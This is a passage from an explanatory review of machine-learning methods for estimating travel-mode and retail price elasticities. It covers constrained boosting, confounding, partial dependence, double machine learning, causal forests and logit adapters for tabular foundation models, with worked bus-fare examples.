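The constraints on curvature also differ between papers. For Swissmetro, Salvadé and Hillel required an extra minute to matter less on longer trips for every mode, although their London data had suggested the opposite for rail. Both rules give plausible signs, but they imply different values of time for long train journeys. The paper compares fitted curves and losses but doesn't compute those values.

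Results on the same survey also cast doubt on the earlier gains from letting tastes vary by person. When travel-time slopes depended on personal characteristics, the test loss was between 0.801 and 0.813, worse than the 0.791 or 0.792 of the boosted MNL without them. In the 2025 paper, the same kind of addition lowered the loss substantially. The two papers used different sets of personal characteristics and slightly different samples, so leakage is only one possible explanation for the difference.

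### What the restrictions cost

The main drawback is losing interactions between inputs. Because each tree in RUMBoost uses one attribute, the effect of a fare on utility cannot depend on income, and the effect of a wait cannot depend on the length of the trip. On the London data, this and the other restrictions raise the loss from LightGBM's 0.6537 to 0.6737. Letting personal characteristics interact freely with one another, but not with the attributes of the trip, lowers the loss to 0.6626, which recovers a little over half of the difference and keeps the curves for time and cost readable.

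Analysts can also allow selected pairs of inputs to interact. Salvadé and Hillel let trees split on both age and travel time and plotted the utility as a map. The utility of cycling was low for older people even on short trips. Separate curves for age and time cannot represent this joint pattern. Analysts have to choose the pairs in advance, and a plot can show only two inputs at a time.

The softmax also has the drawback that when one mode's utility changes, the probabilities of all the other modes change by the same percentage. A nested logit relaxes this restriction by letting the unobserved parts of some utilities be correlated, so that people who leave public transport are more likely to switch to driving than to walking. In the nested version of RUMBoost for London, the estimated correlation between public transport and driving is about 0.26, against 0.45 in the linear nested logit.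 The nesting barely changes the boosted model's loss (0.6731 against 0.6737), but it changes the cross-elasticities, so a planner who needs to know where bus passengers would go cannot choose between the two versions by accuracy.

RUMBoost, its extensions, ParamBoost and the November framework all come from the same two researchers at University College London. Hillel also helped create the London dataset and co-wrote the comparison by Martín-Baos and colleagues. Their code is public, so other groups can check the results. One test would be to fit the models to the simulated choices from that comparison, where the true willingness to pay is known.

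### Predictions beyond the observed range

Constraints and smoothing do not make up for missing data. In the November comparison, the four kinds of curve agree closely where there are many trips and differ at the extremes. The step functions are flat beyond the last cut, as in any forest. ParamBoost's last piece continues past the highest observation, and the monotone constraint determines its direction but not its steepness. The ordinary MNL continues in a straight line and gives very long or expensive trips an extremely low utility, which may be just as wrong.

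Hess and van Cranenburgh (2023) compared logit models, neural networks and two types of model from behavioural research, and found that their predictions worsened at different rates as trips became less like those used for estimation. The model that predicts ordinary test trips best may not be best for predicting choices at a fare that nobody has yet paid.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Extrapolation-enhanced model for travel decision making*, tested this for a random forest by combining it with a theory of how people make decisions. They trained the plain forest and the combined model on one dataset, then tested them on two others that contained choices with attributes outside the training range. In cross-validation on the first dataset, both models were about 80% accurate. Outside the training range, the plain forest did poorly, and the combined model improved precision, the share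 of predictions of an alternative that are correct, by 275% on one test dataset and 22% on the other.

A 275% improvement means that precision was 3.75 times as high. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, the plain forest's precision on that dataset must have been below 27%. The difference between the two test datasets suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how much the new choices differ from the old ones. Precision measures whether the predicted choice is right, so the result does not establish that the combined model's elasticities are accurate. But the test uses choices that people made under conditions the forest had not seen, which is closer to a planner's problem than predicting a random sample of familiar trips.

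## When price is correlated with what drives the choice

A model with smooth curves and the right signs can still wrongly predict how people respond to a fare change. This happens when the fare is correlated with something that affects the choice but is missing from the data, a problem known as confounding.

### A perfect prediction with a positive elasticity

The argument runs as follows:

1. An ensemble learns how often people chose the bus at the fares they faced. It never sees the same trip at a different fare.
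2. Operators do not set fares at random. Fares rise with distance, service quality and season, and richer travellers buy more expensive tickets.
3. Some of these factors also affect whether people take the bus, and the data omit them or record them badly.
4. The difference between the model's predictions at two fares therefore combines the effect of the fare with the effects of those factors.

Suppose a city runs slow buses for $2 and express buses for $3, on different routes. Each extra dollar lowers the share of travellers who take the bus by 10 percentage points, and the express buses' higher speed raises it by 30 points. If 30% of travellers on the slow routes take the bus, then 50% do on the express routes.

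The data include fares but not speeds. A tree that splits at $2.50 predicts 30% and 50%, which is exactly right on every route. Adding speed would not improve the prediction, because the fare already identifies the express buses.

Now the planner raises the fare on the slow buses to $3. The model predicts that the share will rise from 30% to 50%, an arc elasticity of (0.20/0.30)/0.5 = +1.33. In fact it falls to 20%, an elasticity of −0.67. Testing the model on more trips from before the fare change would not reveal the error, because the predictions are exact as long as $3 buses are fast, and that stops being true only when the planner raises the fare.

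### Logit models and designed surveys

The same fault occurs in logit models, and it explains the negative value of time that Martín-Baos and colleagues found for Swiss car trips when their logit left out distance. People prefer to drive on long trips, and long trips cost more. The cost variable picks up this preference, so driving appears to become more attractive as it gets more expensive.

Adding variables can also cause problems. In the London data used by Martín-Baos and colleagues, the estimated final public transport fare already included discounts. When they entered it alongside variables for ticket type and bus discount, the fare coefficient in the logit had the wrong sign.

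Designed surveys avoid confounding for any attribute the researchers set. In the Michigan survey, they varied the wait, transfers and pickups across hypothetical trips, so these attributes had no systematic connection with a respondent's income or habits. Confounding therefore cannot explain why the forest's predictions responded so weakly to them. Travel time, on which the forest and the MNL agreed best, is a partial exception because it depended on where the respondent lived.

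### Retail prices

Shops sometimes change prices because they expect demand to change. *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables* (2026) gives the example of a box of cereal that usually sells for $3.00. If the store raises the price to $3.10 because it expects unusually strong demand, the strong sales make shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are. If this effect is large enough, the estimated elasticity is positive.

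In *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity*, a study by Walmart staff, Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues (2026) report that flexible models trained on sales records "frequently" produce positive elasticities for individual items. They attribute this to seasonal demand and preferences for certain products, but do not say how many items are affected.

Garg and colleagues' remedy is a neural network whose predicted demand can never rise with price. They compared it with LightGBM under the same monotone constraint and with double machine learning, a causal method described below. On a sample of items with known elasticities, the average error was 0.36 for the network, 0.42 for LightGBM and 0.43 for double machine learning, which had no constraint and gave some positive elasticities. They do not report how many items were in the sample or how they obtained the known elasticities,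 so the ranking is weak evidence. The constraint also leaves the confounding in place, so it may only replace a positive elasticity with zero, as in the earlier fare example.

Better demand forecasts need not lead to more reliable elasticities, though Garg and colleagues argue that they do. The bus example shows why, and so does a study of pasta sales at a Russian grocery chain, *Ensemble Method for Censored Demand Prediction* (Ozhegov and Teterina, 2018). The study used 800,000 daily records, more than 60% of them with no sales. Ozhegov and Teterina fitted four models, each with a separate step for predicting zero sales, and combined them, giving the forest a weight of 67%. To measure the price effect, they changed the price and predicted again.

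| Model | Prediction error | Average effect of log price on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.779 | −1.44 |
| Ridge regression | 0.781 | −0.71 |
| Lasso regression | 0.765 | −2.19 |
| Random forest | 0.736 | −0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.684 | −0.92 |

In Ozhegov and Teterina's paper, the machine-learning and econometric price effects have the same sign, but the ensemble's effect is 36% smaller than ordinary regression's and the forest's is 57% smaller. The abstract nevertheless describes the two sets of price sensitivities as similar. Ordinary and ridge regression predict almost equally well, yet one price effect is twice the other. Ozhegov and Teterina attribute the differences between models to variable selection and omitted variables. The flat steps in the forest's predictions may also have weakened its response to price.

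Prior studies give only a rough idea of which retail elasticities are plausible. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (Heredia and Roncel, 2026) cites a review of 191 estimates for beer as a whole, which average about −0.20 after corrections. It also cites a study of separate types of beer, with elasticities from about −1.0 to −5.4. Demand for one type is more elastic because drinkers can switch to another beer more easily than they can give up beer. Heredia and Roncel fitted a neural network to supermarket beer sales and penalised positive elasticities. They caution that their estimates describe the fitted demand under current pricing and are not fully identified causal effects.

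### When partial dependence has a causal meaning

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that partial dependence is the same calculation as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for estimating a causal effect without an experiment. The curve for the fare therefore shows how people would respond to a fare change if the model is accurate and two conditions hold:

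- The fare does not affect any of the other inputs.
- The other inputs account for every common cause of the fare and the choice.

The bus example fails the second condition because the data don't include speed. A model that included each person's number of bus trips last month would fail the first, because a higher fare reduces that number and holding it fixed hides part of the response. Including every available column is therefore not safe. Zhao and Hastie also show that adjusting for a variable affected by two hidden causes can create a spurious association.

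Where the conditions are reasonable, a forest can correct a misleading association. In data on 506 areas around Boston, houses farther from the main employment centres tend to be more expensive, yet the forest's individual curves, which hold crime, house size and other features fixed, fall as the distance grows. But when Zhao and Hastie fitted three kinds of tree ensemble to data on cars, whether fuel economy rose or fell with acceleration time depended on the ensemble. They conclude that such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

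*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows only the natural direct effect on the model's output, which is the effect of changing one input while the others keep their earlier values. If a higher fare makes buses less crowded and this attracts some passengers back, the plot leaves out the effect of reduced crowding.

### Double machine learning step by step

Ensembles are good at prediction, and double machine learning uses them only for that. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) introduced the method. In its simplest form, the partially linear model, the outcome is a constant times the price plus an unknown function of the other inputs. *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which for bus fares has four steps:

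1. Divide the data into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, use the other four to train two models. One predicts the choice from all inputs except the fare, and the other predicts the fare from the same inputs.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. The remainders, called residuals, are the parts of the choice and the fare that the other inputs do not explain.
4. Regress the choice residuals on the fare residuals. The slope is the marginal effect of the fare.

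Step 2 trains the forest on other travellers' data because a forest trained on a traveller's own choice would partly reproduce that choice, making the residual too small.

Suppose the slow and express buses' fares now vary by 50 cents around their averages for reasons unrelated to demand, and the data include speed. The true effect is still −10 points per dollar.

| Service | Fare | Bus share | Predicted fare | Predicted share | Fare residual | Share residual |
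|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $1.50 | 35% | $2.00 | 30% | −$0.50 | +5 points |
| Slow | $2.50 | 25% | $2.00 | 30% | +$0.50 | −5 points |
| Express | $2.50 | 55% | $3.00 | 50% | −$0.50 | +5 points |
| Express | $3.50 | 45% | $3.00 | 50% | +$0.50 | −5 points |

If each row has the same number of travellers, a model trained only on the fare predicts shares of 35%, 40% and 45% at the three fares, a rise of 5 points per dollar. The residuals give the correct slope, −5/0.50 = −10 points per dollar. At the average fare of $2.50 and the average share of 40%, the elasticity is −0.10 × 2.50/0.40 = −0.63.

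The method also tolerates imperfect predictions. Suppose one or both models capture only 80% of the difference between slow and express buses:

| Fare model captures | Choice model captures | Estimated effect per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −10.0 points |
| 100% | 80% | −10.0 points |
| 80% | 100% | −9.6 points |
| 80% | 80% | −8.8 points |

A poor choice model does not bias the estimate here if the fare model is exact, because the choice model's errors are then unrelated to the fare residuals. More generally, the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is very small when both errors are small. If the analyst instead subtracted the 80% choice prediction and regressed the result on the raw fare, the estimate would be only −3 points.

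The main assumption is that the fare residuals from step 3 are unrelated to anything else that affects the choice. No amount of data on the same inputs can verify this. The residuals also can't all be zero. In the original example they would be, because every slow bus cost $2 and every express cost $3, so the slope would be 0/0. This is more useful than the forest's +1.33 because it shows that the data contain no information about the effect of the fare.

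The simple form also assumes that a one-dollar price increase changes everyone's probability by the same number of percentage points. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Logistic Partially Linear Model* (2020) adapts the method to yes-or-no outcomes by assuming the same change in log-odds instead.

### Elasticities from double machine learning

The assumption that leftover price differences are unrelated to demand is most credible when the analyst works for the seller. *Estimation and Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in High-Dimensional Dynamic Panels* (2017) argues that a firm can make this assumption because it has access to the demand information it used to set its prices. The paper calls the leftover differences "price surprises" and multiplies them by product or location characteristics to estimate a separate elasticity for each group.

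In published applications, better adjustment often makes the elasticity more negative. For household gasoline demand in Canada, *De-Biased Machine Learning of Global and Local Parameters Using Regularized Riesz Representers* (2018) reports an elasticity of +0.14 from an ordinary regression and −0.21 from a related debiased method. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.25, so its 95% interval, about −0.70 to +0.28, includes the first estimate. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses data on toy cars, and its estimates became steadily more negative with more powerful adjustment methods, reaching −0.174 when neural networks also processed the product descriptions. Since every improvement moved the estimate in the same direction, any remaining confounding may still be pulling it towards zero.

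The most detailed application is *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026), which studies clothing and shoes on Amazon using 186,335 weekly price changes for 7,725 products. Comparing changes instead of levels removes fixed differences in quality, so an expensive shoe that always sells well does not distort the result. Neural networks then adjusted for each product's text, images and other attributes.

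Amazon does not publish sales, so the study used sales rank instead. A 1% price rise lowered the rank-based index by about 1.1%. This corresponds to a price elasticity of about −1.9, or −1.5 to −2.5 depending on how rank is converted to sales. The estimates from seven combinations of text, images and attributes were almost identical.

This agreement doesn't rule out the main threat, which is something that changes from week to week, such as a promotion or a sudden fashion, because the controls describe the product. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how strong the missing information would have to be to change their conclusion. As a benchmark, they measure how much the images and attributes add to the text. In one version, the images and attributes explain only 0.17% of the remaining variation in the rank changes, and promotions could easily explain more.

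If the analyst cannot observe what drives prices, another option is to use only the price differences that come from costs. The cereal study predicts retail prices from the store's acquisition costs and promotions. It then compares store-weeks with the same promotions and price residuals but different predicted prices. This requires the cost-driven differences to be unrelated to unobserved demand. A transit planner could not use fuel prices in this way, because they also affect the cost of driving.

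### Causal forests

Double machine learning gives an average effect, or one for each group the analyst defines. A causal forest looks for the groups in the data. It splits the data where the effect of price differs most, whereas an ordinary forest splits where the outcome differs most. For each traveller, it then regresses the choice residuals on the price residuals, using the same kind of weights as a local linear forest.

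Suppose a fare residual of 50 cents is associated with a choice residual of −8 points among car owners and −2 points among other travellers. The forest would estimate effects of −16 points per dollar for car owners and −4 for the others, which average −10 if the groups are equally large. The same assumption as before must hold within each group, and each group must have enough leftover price variation.

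The trees are usually "honest", meaning they use different people to choose the splits and to estimate the effects. *Causal Tree Estimation of Heterogeneous Household Response to Time-Of-Use Electricity Pricing Schemes* (2018) grew 15,000 such trees on data from 1,001 households, some of which were assigned to a tariff that varied with the time of day. Each tree used half of the households, divided equally between choosing splits and estimating effects. The most responsive quarter of households reduced their peak use by 0.150 kWh per half-hour, while the least responsive quarter showed no significant reduction. The researchers didn't have to model why households faced different prices, because the households had not chosen their tariffs.

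An analyst who uses a causal forest on ordinary price data still has to choose an assumption. *When Do Treatment Changes Identify Causal Effects?* (2026) estimates the price elasticity of cigarette demand under four sets of assumptions, using both ordinary regression and causal forests. If the elasticity depends on the price level, one of the four sets leads to a different average of the responses than the others do, and the data reject the condition under which the averages would be the same.

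Applications to travel are few. The review *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?* (2024) cites a 2022 study of how discounts on Swiss train tickets affected demand. *Estimating Heterogeneity in Travel Mode Choice Shifts with Causal Forests* (2026) studies mode choice using US travel surveys from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. It estimates the effect of the pandemic, so it provides no fare or travel time elasticities.

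### Letting a logit carry the response

Setting prices requires both a demand forecast and an estimate of the causal effect of price. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (2023) argues this in the context of an online fashion retailer and trains separate models for demand, price and the effect of price. A 2026 proposal for choice models instead uses a constrained logit to estimate the response to price and a flexible model to improve the predictions.

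In a May 2026 workshop paper, *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, Wang, Sun and colleagues first tested Mitra, a tabular foundation model. This is a neural network trained in advance on many tables of data so that it can make predictions on a new one with little setup. They raised the cost of an alternative by 1% of its observed range and checked whether the predicted probability of choosing it fell.

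| | Swissmetro survey | London trips |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MNL | 63.7% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy, Mitra | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Cases where Mitra's probability fell | 90.3% | 50.8% |
| Mitra's median value of time | 0.30 francs an hour | £7.47 (public transport), −£5.70 (driving) |

They attribute the London result to confounding, since wealthier travellers take more expensive trips and have strong preferences about how they travel. This explanation is plausible but untested. A function with small random bumps and no overall slope would also give a rate close to one half.

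*Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), the group's second paper, gives evidence that confounding is not the only cause. It adds a stated-preference survey in which 728 people chose between wearable devices at different prices. On this survey, the predicted probability of choosing a device fell as its price rose in only 45.6% of cases for Mitra and 40.8% for TabPFN, another tabular model. If the survey varied prices independently of everything else, as such designs usually do, confounding cannot explain these results. Part of the reason may be that respondents saw only a few prices, and a slightly higher price falls between them.

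The proposed remedy, which the researchers call an adapter, works in two stages. They first fit an MNL whose time and cost coefficients must be negative. They then freeze its coefficients and train a small neural network that turns the flexible model's predicted probabilities, q, into a correction for each alternative:

Vᵢ = logit utilityᵢ + gᵢ(q)

They predict the response to a fare change by changing the fare in the logit utility while leaving q at its original value. The correction is then a constant for that traveller, so the direction of the response and the value of time are the same as in the logit. Any model that gives probabilities, including a random forest, can supply q.

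If both parts are trained together, the correction can take over the effect of cost, because q already reflects costs. When Wang and colleagues trained them together on the two travel datasets, the cost coefficient shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3.

The adapter using Mitra's predictions was 12.6 points more accurate than the MNL on Swissmetro when the same respondents appeared in the training and test data. The gain was 5.7 points on new respondents, and 1.5 points for London households not seen in training.

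### Recomputing the predictions after a price change

Keeping q fixed is a strong assumption, because the flexible model's prediction would have been different at a higher fare. The June paper tests the effect of letting q change. The table shows the change in each alternative's predicted share, in percentage points, when its cost rises by 10%.

| Cost that rises | MNL | Adapter, q fixed | Mitra alone |
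|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro survey: train | −0.41 | −0.20 | −1.89 |
| Swissmetro survey: Swissmetro | −1.56 | −0.94 | −6.33 |
| Swissmetro survey: car | −1.10 | −0.64 | −1.27 |
| London: public transport | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| London: driving | −0.29 | −0.23 | +0.98 |

When the researchers recomputed q at the higher cost, the adapter's responses on Swissmetro became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, close to those of the flexible model alone. In 8 of 10 runs on the London data, the adapter then predicted that a higher driving cost would lead more people to drive. The individual values of time also moved away from the logit's, by a median of 10 to 38% depending on the dataset, model and alternative.

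A planner therefore has two very different answers for Swissmetro, and the study includes no real price change to show which is closer to the truth. The researchers recommend keeping q fixed because they have no validated rule for anything in between.

Even with q fixed, the adapter changes the logit's elasticities, and its share changes are only 48 to 90% as large. For a traveller with a 0.35 probability of taking the bus and a coefficient of −0.1, the logit's marginal effect is −0.1 × 0.35 × 0.65 = −0.023. If the correction raises the probability to 0.8, the effect becomes −0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.016.

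The smaller responses are probably underestimates. A logit's coefficients are larger when less of the choice looks random, and the correction explains some of what looked random before. The coefficients would therefore need to be larger to describe the same behaviour, but the second stage keeps them at their old values.

### Whose value of time it is

The adapter's value of time matches the logit's by construction, so its plausibility is not independent evidence that the method works. The two papers by the same group illustrate this. Each reports an adapter whose value of time is identical to that of its own logit, but the logits differ:

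| Value of time per hour | May paper | June paper |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro survey | 79.7 francs | 91.6 francs |
| London public transport | £1.76 | £19.8 |
| London driving | £18.3 | £39.0 |

The London public transport value rose elevenfold between the May and June papers. The May paper used a sample of 10,000 London trips, the June paper used all 81,086, and the utility formula may also have changed. The May paper describes its £1.76 as consistent with the literature for short urban trips, although it quotes a benchmark of £5 to £20 for London commuters.

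The adapter would also reproduce a logit's confounding. If the analyst left distance out of the utility for driving, the best-fitting cost coefficient would be positive, and the sign constraint would push it close to zero instead. The value of time would then be very large, and the correction could not change it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage cannot repair a badly specified logit. They suggest using ideas from double machine learning so that the flexible model helps estimate the cost and time coefficients, but leave this to future work.
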